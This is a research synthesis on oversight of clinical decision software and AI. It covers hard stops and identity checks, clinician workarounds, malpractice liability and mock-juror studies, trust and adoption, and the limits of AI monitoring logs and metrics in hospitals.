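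The evidence on prescribing alerts in general has similar gaps. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies, most of which examined alerts that interrupt the prescriber. Prescribing improved in eight of 13 randomised trials and in 50 of 56 other studies. The lower success rate in randomised trials suggests that before-and-after studies overstate the benefit of alerts. Only about ten studies measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit.

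### Re-entering the patient's identity

A doctor with several charts open can easily order a drug for the wrong person. A forced identity check is meant to prevent this, and its effects are easier to measure than those of most controls. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (2013), Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues looked for orders that a clinician placed, quickly cancelled and then placed for a different patient. They checked 223 of these events and found that 170 (76%) were true wrong-patient orders. From this they estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009.

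Researchers randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of two checks or to none. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, one check showed the patient's name, sex and age, which the clinician confirmed with a single click, and the other blocked the order screen until the clinician typed in the patient's initials, sex and age. Across 901,776 ordering sessions, the single click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient event by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and typing in the details reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%).

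Retyping added 6.6 seconds to each session. A similar check in a Bronx emergency department added 6.2 seconds, or 4.0 for clinicians who knew the system well, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016).

Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, tested a check that made doctors in five New York emergency departments wait 2.5 seconds before they could confirm the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 according to NEJM Journal Watch. After two years, they were still about 25% below the original rate.

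The pause added about two minutes to a shift, but the check appeared so often that doctors spent 1.5 hours on it for each error it prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what would have happened to the mistaken orders without the check. Both trials counted orders that clinicians cancelled themselves, usually before the orders could hurt anyone. The researchers used these near misses as a stand-in for uncaught errors, which are more dangerous but harder to count.

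Forced restrictions on ordering do not always work. *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with 3,356 clinicians and about 4.5 million ordering sessions. Half the clinicians could open only one patient's record at a time, and the others could open up to four. American safety guidance had recommended the one-record limit since 2016. According to *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026), the trial and several non-randomised studies found that the limit did not reduce wrong-patient orders, and the revised guidance no longer recommends it.

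Some changes reduce these errors without interrupting prescribers. Weatherford and colleagues cite two large non-randomised studies in which clinicians made fewer wrong-patient orders when the record showed the patient's photograph. Columbia University reports that a neonatal unit cut the odds of a near miss by 36% by giving newborns more distinct temporary names, such as "Wendysgirl Jackson", after the mother's first name, instead of "Babygirl Jackson". This was a before-and-after study in one unit, but the apparent benefit was nearly as large as that of retyping, and the new names took prescribers no extra time per order.

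### Workarounds

Clinicians who find a control too slow may try to work around it. In Powers and colleagues' review, ten studies covered users' experience, and three of them found poor acceptance and workarounds.

Clinicians may work around a hard stop or forced step. One hospital made doctors record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could complete a note template. Documentation did not improve, and doctors said they avoided the template. Weatherford and colleagues report that when hospitals limited clinicians to one open record, some used a colleague's login or gave orders aloud. An order under someone else's name is harder to trace, and a spoken order bypasses the software's checks.

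Users may also enter whatever answer lets them continue. In another study from the review, the researchers suspected that staff entered false data to stay below the level that triggered a hard stop. In a third, doctors had to complete a pain assessment, and many took the quickest path through it even when that produced contradictory records. A colleague who reads the chart later may treat a false entry as a clinical fact, and a false reason may become evidence in a legal dispute.

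Even an accurate answer may not show that anyone checked the patient's identity. In the Bronx emergency department, the identity box did not cover the whole screen. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* points out that a doctor could copy the initials and birth year from the open chart, and they would match even if it was the wrong patient's chart. Nurses can get around barcode checks in a similar way by scanning a copy of a patient's wristband away from the bedside.

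A doctor whose order is blocked can order something else. In the Strom trial, switching to a different antibiotic would have counted as a success whether or not it was a good choice for the patient. A hospital that introduces a hard stop therefore needs to look at what doctors order instead, as well as how many blocked orders they abandon.

Workarounds are not inevitable. Studies that reported better acceptance attributed it to involving users, testing several versions and responding quickly to complaints. One also suggested that staff tolerated its hard stops because they rarely saw them.

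### Forced steps with AI

The most promising forced step for AI is to require clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. They then have to think about the case independently, and any disagreement with the AI becomes visible.

Everett and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested this order in a randomised trial of diagnosis, released as a preprint. One group saw the AI's opinion first, and the other worked through each case with conventional resources before seeing it. In the second group, adding the AI's opinion raised the score for practical decisions about the patient by 14.9% (95% confidence interval 6% to 23%) over conventional resources alone. The score rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Clinicians can therefore still benefit from advice after committing to an answer. This result does not show that judging first is better than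 seeing the AI first, or that it helps clinicians catch wrong advice.

Judging first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 when the AI went first, a difference that could be due to chance. Six participants, all in the group that had to judge first, did not follow the instructions. Without their cases, the gap grew to 92 seconds, which was statistically significant and would add about half an hour over 20 cases a day. But the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and dropping people from only one group can bias a comparison. Still, if some volunteers skip the step in an experiment, busy clinicians will probably skip it too unless the software enforces it.

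Having clinicians record a judgement before they see the AI's answer reveals disagreements, but they still have to resolve them correctly. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and a doctor working alone is right in 78. They agree on the right answer in 72 cases and on the same wrong answer in four. They disagree in the other 24, and the AI is right in 18 of those. To do better than always deferring to the AI, the doctor has to settle more than 18 of the 24 disagreements correctly, or over 75%. If she settles only two-thirds correctly, she is right in 88 cases, two fewer than if she had always accepted the AI's answer. The forced step helps when she has some way to settle a disagreement, such as examining the patient again or ordering another test.

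The four shared errors would stay hidden, and there could be more of them if the AI saw the clinician's answer before giving its own. The analysis of 58 cases showed that a model is far more likely to repeat the clinician's diagnoses when it answers second. A hospital can avoid this by saving the clinician's judgement without sending it to the model.

A forced confirmation after the AI gives its answer is quicker. In *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings*, a randomised study of a prototype, doctors had to review and confirm the software's assessment of each patient's risk of heart disease and stroke. They still decided 12% (about ten seconds) faster than doctors without AI. The doctors generally liked the tool but doubted its accuracy. A step this quick is easy to accept, but a doctor can also confirm a wrong assessment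 in a few seconds.

### When a hard stop is defensible

A hard stop prevents some wrong actions and delays some right ones. Let *p* be the share of blocked actions that are wrong, *H* the average harm avoided by stopping a wrong one, and *D* the average harm from holding up a right one. The block does more good than harm when:

**p × H > (1 − p) × D, or equivalently p > D ÷ (H + D)**

If delaying a right action does a tenth as much harm as allowing a wrong one, more than about 9% of the blocked actions must be wrong for a hard stop to prevent more harm than it causes. The threshold is 50% if the two harms are equal and about 91% if delay is ten times as harmful.

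A hospital choosing between a hard stop and a soft one should judge the hard stop only by the actions that a soft stop would have let through. In those cases a clinician read the warning and decided to go ahead, so she is more likely to have had a good reason. A hard stop can therefore look justified across all orders for a drug but do harm among the orders that a soft stop would have allowed.

*D* depends on how dangerous waiting is and how long releasing the block takes, including when someone forgets to request it. A hard stop is therefore easiest to defend when the action is nearly always wrong, delay is safe and release is fast. The formula would sometimes justify blocking actions that are usually right, but it leaves out staff time and workarounds. Each unjustified block also gives clinicians another reason to work around the next one.

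Strom's example of a suitable case for a hard stop is prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. The prescription is almost certainly a mistake, and acne treatment can wait. The drug combination in his trial failed each of the three conditions for some patients. About 300 patients a year at the Pennsylvania hospitals received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, and some could not safely wait. The order could be released quickly, but not if the prescriber forgot to call.

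Identity re-entry is defensible for a different reason. Nearly all the orders it holds up are for the right patient, but the clinician can release each one herself in a few seconds, so *D* is close to zero. Its main drawback is the total time clinicians spend on re-entry.

Few AI alerts are accurate enough to justify a hard stop. The updated Epic sepsis model, for example, was right about only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged. A rule requiring a second doctor's approval before staff could discharge flagged patients would hold back roughly three to seven patients without sepsis for each one with it. That might be acceptable if the second doctor could see these patients within minutes, but not if the patients had to wait overnight.

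The same test applies when the hospital blocks the software instead of the clinician. Under a clinician-in-the-loop rule, an AI agent that renews prescriptions must wait for a person's approval. This protects a patient whose drug or dose should change, but if the reviewer is on leave and nobody covers for her, another patient may run out of a drug he needs every day. Before adopting the rule, the hospital has to decide who approves renewals when the reviewer is away and how long a request can wait before someone else takes it over.

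## Liability, trust and adoption

A clinician who is free to override an AI system may still have strong reasons not to. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describe an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the nodule as highly suspicious for cancer. She must choose between the two readings, and her choice affects who bears the consequences of a mistake.

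| | The nodule is benign | The nodule is cancer |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts the flag | The patient has a biopsy he did not need, with the worry and expense it brings | The patient gets treatment in time |
| She overrides it | The patient avoids a biopsy, but she has to document her reasons and reassure him | Treatment starts late, and she may be liable for the delay |

If a doctor wrongly accepts an AI's flag, the harm falls mainly on the patient, but if she wrongly overrides it, she may be harmed too. In an example with invented numbers, an unnecessary biopsy does the patient 1 unit of harm and a delayed cancer diagnosis does 20. A biopsy is then in the patient's interest if the chance of cancer is above about 5% (1 ÷ 21). After considering both the scan and the flag, the doctor puts the chance at 3%, so she judges that the patient is better off without a biopsy. But if a missed cancer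 would also do her the equivalent of 30 units of harm through blame and litigation, and she counts that harm, the threshold falls to about 2% (1 ÷ 51) and she orders the biopsy anyway. The time it takes to justify an override gives her another reason to order it.

Hindsight makes wrongly overriding an AI look worse. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, it is hard to convince lay jurors to excuse a specialist for missing it. An AI mark points out the abnormality in advance, and *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep these marks permanently in the image archive.

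### The liability sink

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, argue that this position is unfair as well as uncomfortable. They compare the clinician to a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from a machine, because the clinician draws liability away from those who designed, bought or approved the AI system. Lawton, whose declaration of interests lists him as "a potential liability sink", heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, England.

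In most decision support, as Lawton and colleagues describe it, software recommends a course of action, such as starting a patient with diabetes on insulin, and the doctor either accepts the recommendation or substitutes her own decision. She may not know that the tool is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its recommendation may make her doubt her own assessment. Yet under National Health Service (NHS) guidance in England, a health professional must take the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. The doctor is therefore responsible for a recommendation she had little power to shape or check. Lawton and colleagues compare her to the driver of a partly automated car. They report that in many Tesla collisions, the Autopilot software disengaged less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to do anything.

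English law makes it easier to sue the clinician than the developer. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence than a product liability claim against the developer, which requires the patient to identify and prove a defect in software that even experts may struggle to interpret. Lawton and colleagues say that software supplied without hardware does not appear to count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Where the Act does apply, courts assess whether the product was defective when it was supplied, so later updates are not relevant.

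Her hospital usually pays, through vicarious liability, which makes an employer answer for wrongs that employees commit in their work. But the court must first find the employee at fault. The doctor could try to recover part of the damages from the developer, but she would have to show that the developer was liable, and its contract may exclude such claims. An employed doctor in England who serves as a "sink" therefore takes on more of the blame than of the financial loss. But Lawton and colleagues point out that clinicians involved in safety incidents may suffer depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress. Many recover partly by learning from what went wrong, which is harder when nobody can explain the software's error.

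### What courts have decided

Case law on clinical AI is sparse, as Mello and Guha note in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*. *Liability Risk Healthcare AI* (2024), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes their review of 803 court cases and closer study of 51 decisions. These concerned physical injuries from AI and other software, and some were unrelated to healthcare.

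According to *Malpractice Claims Involving AI Tools Are Emerging*, most of the cases involved defective or malfunctioning software, including software that hospitals had failed to update, which suggests that clinicians do not bear all the liability. Other cases alleged that physicians were negligent in using software to make decisions. Some of these alleged that the physician should have ignored a wrong recommendation, so physicians can face a claim even when they follow the software's advice.

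Developers can also face liability claims. In 2020, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* said that courts seemed reluctant to hold them liable. But the American Council on Science and Health describes a US case, *Lowe v. Cerner*, in which the court held that patients had a viable claim that a defective interface in drug-management software had misled physicians. The ruling allowed the claim to proceed but did not find Cerner at fault.

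| Possible defendant | Route to liability | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Negligence, if her care falls below a reasonable professional standard | When following or rejecting AI advice breaches that standard |
| Hospital | Vicarious liability for staff, or its own failures in training, maintenance or updates | How thoroughly it must test a tool before and after buying it |
| Developer | Product liability or negligence | How a patient can prove a defect in an opaque model |

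English courts would probably judge the endocrinologist by the tests they apply to any doctor. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, describes the two main ones. Under the 1957 case *Bolam*, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did. *Bolitho* (1997) adds that this opinion must have a logical basis. Berz argues that a doctor does not automatically breach her duty by declining to follow a statistically superior machine. The doctor would have a duty to rely on AI only if her institution had endorsed the tool and she had enough information to judge its output in the case at hand.

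On this view, the endocrinologist would be fairly safe from liability if other specialists would also have called the nodule a cyst and she had recorded why she did. Doctors must also explain diagnostic uncertainty to patients, so instead of accepting or overriding the software's result, she can tell the patient that her reading differs from the software's and let him decide about the biopsy. Berz would also let courts draw conclusions against whoever failed to preserve or disclose information under their control, so that a hospital or developer could not benefit from the model's opacity.

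Legislation may shift some liability towards developers. The European Union has revised its Product Liability Directive to cover software explicitly, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The EU withdrew a separate proposal for an AI liability directive. Lawton and colleagues argue that the United Kingdom may need a similar reform of product liability.

The liability sink is therefore a sound account of whom English patients could most easily sue, but only a prediction about who will lose. The small number of cases is little reassurance, because lawsuits lag behind new technology. Berlin found that in Cook County, Illinois, the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than ten years after its introduction, the first over CT after eight years, and the first over MRI after four.

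### How mock jurors judge an override

With so few real cases, researchers have turned to experiments. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) analysed answers from 1,356 American adults. Each participant read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer, in which an AI tool recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose or one five times as high. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

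In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, not on juries.

| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
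|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | High | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| High | High | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | About 6.1 |
| High | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 sample, a doctor who went against the software scored about 1.2 points lower than one who followed it and gave the same dose, whichever dose that was. Departing from standard care lowered her score by less, 0.7 points. In the 2023 sample, going against the software lowered her score by only about 0.4 points, and departing from standard care by about 0.3. The two samples were recruited differently, so the drop does not prove that attitudes to AI changed.

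The German physicians' ratings provide some evidence of how doctors judge a colleague who uses AI. The physicians were more lenient than laypeople. They rated a doctor who followed the AI's advice to give the high dose about as favourably as one who followed its advice to give the standard dose, but they were clearly harsher on a doctor who gave the high dose against its advice. However, they were judging whether the decision was reasonable, not whether they would respect the doctor or refer a patient to her.

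Both research teams conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI, but their results suggest that the law may discourage doctors from overriding the AI. The experiments assume that the patient has already been harmed, but a good override makes harm less likely. Suppose that the AI's dose would harm ten patients in 100 and the doctor's own dose would harm two. If half of the harmed patients won their claims when she followed the AI, and three-quarters won when she overrode it, she would lose five cases by following it and an average of 1.5 by overriding it. A good override protects the endocrinologist less, because an unnecessary biopsy will probably do too little harm to prompt a claim.

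Radiology experiments show a similar penalty. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people hypothetical lawsuits over missed findings. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned, half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. When both had missed it, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third.

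How a hospital organises the reading of scans may also affect blame. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the same team randomly assigned 282 people to one of two versions of the brain-bleed case. In both, the AI correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist disagreed. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty of care if she had read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% if she had also read it before seeing the AI's result. The lower figure is close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the earlier study when the story did not mention AI, although the two experiments differed in their participants and questions. Recording a judgement first may therefore protect the radiologist as well as preserve her independence, but it requires a second reading. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether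 it would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, describes the incentive to agree with AI: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He says patients then face extra tests and anxiety.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study not specific to medicine, a third of 199 mock jurors assigned some fault to an AI system. When told that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, they often shifted that blame to its user or the victim. This roughly fits the liability-sink argument, except that the victim can absorb liability too.

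These controlled experiments can show what changes mock jurors' opinions, but real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial, though the parties may settle with a likely verdict in mind. None of the experiments tested whether fear of a verdict makes clinicians defer to AI.

### Trust, reliance and adoption

A doctor who accepts a flag to avoid a lawsuit is relying on a tool that she does not trust. Researchers often use "trust", "reliance" and "adoption" as if they were interchangeable, but each refers to something different:

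- Trust is a state of mind. Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, define it as an intention to accept vulnerability because one expects good things of another party.
- Reliance is what a clinician does in a particular case, when she acts on an output.
- Adoption is a decision by a hospital or clinician to start using a tool and keep using it.

A hospital may switch on software that its radiologists ignore, which is adoption without reliance. A doctor may trust a tool but rarely use it because it loads too slowly. Surveys and interviews mostly measure trust or intentions, experiments with planted errors measure reliance, and computer logs can measure use. Findings about trust, reliance or use are weak evidence about the other two.

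### What patients and clinicians say

*Endoscopist and Patients' Values and Preferences on Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopy* (Ahmad, de Groof and colleagues, 2026) reports that 92.3% of patients want an endoscopist's oversight. This is evidence about attitudes, from an online survey of 1,237 people in 2023. The 92.3% agreed that the physician "should always remain responsible for the decision" when AI assists. Only a quarter of those surveyed had been gastroenterology patients, and more than half were 30 or younger.

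About three-quarters of the participants also supported using AI to help analyse the images. Having a responsible physician may make AI more acceptable to them. But the researchers did not compare attitudes to AI with and without oversight, so they cannot say whether or how much oversight raises acceptance.

Human oversight may reassure patients but worry clinicians. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, a review that uses diabetes as its example, notes that patients want more clinical oversight while clinicians want more protection from liability. Ahmad and colleagues also surveyed 476 endoscopists, of whom 47% were concerned about liability for errors linked to AI. Even so, 56% thought the endoscopist should be responsible for an error, compared with 45% of patients. Patients were much more likely than endoscopists to name the hospital (32% against 8%).

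Those answers may partly reflect the lack of an option to share responsibility. *Radiologist burnout* reports that in a European Society of Radiology survey of radiologists, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

Many clinicians say they want AI tools, even though some worry about blame. About 84% of the endoscopists said they would probably use software to detect colon polyps when it was available. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* pooled surveys in the same field and found that 80% of respondents were interested in using AI. On average, 38% raised concerns about accountability for misdiagnosis, but the confidence interval ran from 9% to 73%, so this worry may be rare or very common depending on whom researchers ask.

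Chupetlovska and colleagues interviewed 18 radiologists with AI experience at hospitals in Amsterdam and Zurich. All 18 named speed and time savings as a condition of use, 17 named accuracy or reliability, and 15 wanted to retain human oversight. Only three said they would tolerate some false alarms, provided they could check them quickly and the software could catch what a person might miss. Three would accept a slower tool if it improved care, but two would reject even a very accurate one if it slowed them down considerably. One said that even an accurate AI would go unused if it took ten minutes per scan. Radiologists may therefore insist on reviewing a tool's output and then abandon the tool because the review takes too long.

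Radiologists' fear of liability seems to have faded with experience at one NHS service that introduced software to prioritise chest X-rays. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* describes interviews held there before and after the introduction. Beforehand, liability was the radiologists' main legal and ethical concern. Some were wary of disagreeing with the software but soon felt comfortable overriding it, because they had the patient's history and earlier images, which the software lacked. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without the software. The radiologists' confidence may not last, because patients in the study expected to become less forgiving of errors as the technology improved.

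Psychiatrists may find it harder to become comfortable with AI because they have no image to check. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, physicians worried about defending a decision in court if their own assessment conflicted with a suicide-risk tool. Following the tool did not seem safe to them either. One said that a psychiatrist who trusted the machine would still be at fault if the patient died.

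AI agents could make the problem worse by acting before anyone has reviewed their decisions. The 25 German doctors and nurses in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* expected to delegate actions to such systems while remaining responsible for them. This was a prediction rather than an account of their own experience.

An ethnographic study suggests that this burden falls unevenly on staff. For *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, Van Voorst held roundtable discussions with 121 clinicians and 35 ethicists and engineers. She found that responsibility for algorithmic decisions was unevenly distributed and that oversight was weaker where clinicians lacked digital skills. Such discussions can uncover problems that a survey would miss, but they cannot establish how often the problems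 occur or whether changing the rules would solve them.

### What clinicians and hospitals do

Figures on how much clinicians use AI are harder to explain than their opinions of it. New York clinicians left most AI-drafted replies unused, while San Diego nurses usually accepted COMPOSER's sepsis alerts. Neither study compared a stricter oversight rule with a looser one, so neither can show the effect of review or fear of blame on use.

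Hospitals have also withdrawn or suspended tools, such as Strom's hard stop, one academic centre's medication alerts and, during the COVID-19 pandemic, a sepsis model. The reasons in these cases were delays or unhelpful alerts, not lawsuits.

Strom's trial offers the strongest evidence of causation because it was randomised, but the ethics board ended it, so it does not show how many clinicians would have stopped using the alert on their own. Individual clinicians may stop using a tool for less visible reasons, such as too many alerts, slow mandatory steps or a suspicion that managers are monitoring them. Liability may well be another reason, but so far the only evidence is what clinicians say and how mock jurors react.

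### When declining a tool is the right choice

Clinicians sometimes have good reason to decline a tool, though a hospital that wants value for money may treat low use as a problem to fix. Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability on the case at hand justifies. Dennstädt and colleagues describe it as neither dismissing AI by reflex nor accepting it blindly.

The right amount of reliance on AI can differ between two tools used in colonoscopy. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* reports a trial of polyp-detection software at 12 English hospitals, in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 56.6% of patients with the software and 48.4% without it. A doctor who refused to use it in similar patients might miss growths that she could have removed.

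In one multicentre study, software that classifies polyps after the doctor has found them was right 71.6% of the time, compared with 75.2% for experienced endoscopists. An experienced endoscopist who always deferred to it would have an acceptance rate of 100% but make about 36 more mistakes per 1,000 polyps. The software could still help her as a second opinion, because accuracy rose to 78.1% when the endoscopist and the software agreed. When they disagree, she can send the polyp to a pathologist.

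Even a good tool may add little for some patients. In a trial of people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer, doctors found an average of 0.64 adenomas per colonoscopy with or without detection software. In a Spanish screening programme, the software did not increase the detection of advanced growths (34.8% of procedures with it, 34.6% without). And in a trial of almost 30,000 people at 24 hospitals, AI lengthened examinations of the upper digestive tract without significantly improving the detection of stomach tumours. An endoscopist who switched the software off for these uses would lower the hospital's adoption figures, but her patients might be no worse off.

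Fear of blame interferes with calibrating trust because it can push a doctor to accept a tool's output however unreliable the tool is. Lawton and colleagues suggest a design that would ease this pressure. Instead of recommending insulin, diabetes software could predict how each treatment would affect the patient's blood results or risk of a heart attack. The doctor would then weigh the options with the patient, without having to override a single recommendation. Lawton and colleagues claim only that she would be answering for a decision she understood, not that she would be free of liability. The design remains a proposal, and a wrong prediction could still harm a patient.

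To decide how far to trust a tool that flags suspicious thyroid nodules, an endocrinologist needs to know how often it is right when it flags a nodule she considers benign. If two in 100 such nodules proved to be cancer, she could reasonably override most of the flags, given the 5% threshold in the earlier example. If 15 did, she should order more biopsies, even if she felt sure that each nodule was a cyst. The tool's overall accuracy is a poor guide because it includes obvious cancers and cysts, on which she and the tool would agree.

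## What monitoring records and what it can show

An endocrinologist disagrees with a thyroid tool on too few nodules to learn how often the tool is right in those cases. Her hospital could work this out by recording each flag, her response and the eventual diagnosis. It also needs records because clinicians can satisfy a sign-off rule without reading the tool's output. *AI Monitoring*, a blog post from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), an American non-profit, argues that governance determines what needs oversight but only monitoring shows whether the oversight works.

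Many hospitals lack evidence from monitoring. In 2024, only 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*. Most of the hospitals that did had no continuous check for drift, a change in patients, equipment or practice that can make a model less accurate. Developers often don't plan for monitoring either. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release.

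Article 72 of the EU AI Act covers monitoring after a system reaches the market. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* suggests including clinicians' overrides among the measures, and using procurement contracts to specify whether the provider or the hospital collects each measure.

### One output in the log

An ordinary audit log records who opened a chart and when, but not what an AI model produced. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard called MedLog that creates a record each time a model runs. The record's nine fields cover the event's time and identifier, the model version, the user, the patient, the inputs, internal details such as confidence scores, the output, the outcome and any feedback.

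| When | What happens | What the log should keep |
|---|---|---|
| 9:14 | The software marks a possible nodule in the left lung | Model version, image identifier, score, alert threshold and position of the mark |
| 9:31 | A radiologist opens the scan | Who she is, and whether her screen displayed the mark |
| 9:32 | She dismisses the mark | The override and her reason, "old scar" |
| 9:34 | She edits the report that the software drafted, then signs it | The draft and the signed text |
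| 14 weeks later | A CT scan finds cancer in the left lung | The diagnosis, linked to the original output |

When a radiologist dismisses an AI mark on a lung scan and the patient is later found to have cancer, the AI log may not show whether the override was careless. The cancer may be in a different part of the lung from the mark, and nobody could check this if the log held only the score. The radiologist may also have compared the scan with one from two years earlier, which the log would not show. On a hospital ward, it can be unclear whose decision it was, because several people may respond to the same output.

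The log also has to cover patients for whom the software appeared to do nothing. Kirchhoff and colleagues recommend recording which patients were eligible, whether the software was running and whether its output reached the screen. Otherwise, if a sepsis model crashed overnight and 40 patients had no alerts, the log would look the same as if the model had scored all 40 as low risk.

Noori and colleagues suggest that hospitals keep full records during pilots and after major updates, and only samples at other times.

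### What each measure can show

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time on screen | Whether a clinician had time to read the output | The page may stay open while she takes a phone call |
| Edits | What clinicians change | Few edits may mean good drafts or no reading |
| Acceptances | How often outputs go on to affect care | Agreement after a careful check looks the same as a reflex click |
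| Overrides | Where clinicians and the software disagree | A high rate may mean a careless clinician or a bad model |
| Stated reasons | Faults that many users report | Staff may pick the quickest option |
| Later diagnoses | Whether the clinician or the software was right | They arrive late, and mostly for patients who had more tests |
| Planted errors | The share of known errors that reviewers catch | They may be easier or harder to spot than real ones |
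| Audio or video | What people said and did | Neither records what a clinician was thinking, and people may behave differently when recorded |

Time on screen is most useful when it is very short, because a note can be open long enough to read without the doctor reading any of it. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) reports a median length of 734 words for scribe notes at UW Health in Wisconsin. At 250 words a minute, a note of that length takes about three minutes to read. A doctor who signed it after five seconds cannot have read it all, unless she had already read it in another app.

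Edit counts include both corrections and other changes. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a study at UCI Health in California, where clinicians made 1,804 word-level edits to scribe drafts of 200 consultations, or about nine per consultation. In interviews, they said they edited to fix transcription errors and omissions, but also to meet billing and legal requirements. The count does not measure how long the edits took or how much they mattered. Deleting "no" from "no chest pain" is a single edit, yet it may matter more than rewriting a paragraph. Kirchhoff and colleagues therefore recommend pairing edit counts with checks for changed doses and negations, and with clinical audits of a sample of notes.

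Overrides are just as hard to interpret. At a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, Noori and colleagues logged alerts from a model that uses a wearable sensor to predict worsening tetanus. Clinicians ignored alerts more often for patients with the most severe disease, even though they judged more of those alerts to reflect real illness. They may have had alert fatigue or already known these patients were deteriorating.

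Later events can sometimes show whether the clinician or the alert was right. For one of the tetanus patients, clinicians dismissed or doubted five alerts that came in the six hours before the disease reached its most severe grade. Another 20 alerts were false, and the override log alone could not have distinguished them from those five.

Recorded diagnoses are also biased, because a clinician's decision affects who gets tested. Suppose a radiologist accepts ten AI marks and overrides ten. The ten patients whose marks she accepted get CT scans, which show that six of the marks were false. The other ten get no further tests, so the log contains no evidence against her overrides, even if some were wrong. Treatment can also distort the record. If an alert prompts early antibiotics that prevent sepsis, the log may count the alert as a false alarm.

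A recording of a consultation is a better check on an AI scribe than the doctor's memory, especially for omissions. But listening to 50 consultations of 15 minutes each takes 12.5 hours, and comparing them with the notes takes longer still. Video can show that a nurse went to the bedside after an alert, but not whether she considered sepsis when she got there.

### When a measure becomes a target

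When managers set a target for a measure, staff change their behavior to meet it. In the earlier example, 98 of the 114 sepsis alerts are false. If the hospital told staff to override no more than 40% of alerts, they would have to accept at least 69, including at least 53 false ones. The override rate would look better, but more patients would get tests or antibiotics they did not need.

A minimum reading time would encourage doctors to leave notes open while doing something else, and a minimum number of edits would encourage them to rephrase sentences that were already correct. For this reason, Kirchhoff and colleagues warn against using the similarity between draft and final note as a performance target. Doctors may also adapt without being dishonest. A doctor who knows that managers count her overrides may accept the software's suggestions more often when she is unsure.

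### Finding the errors that got through

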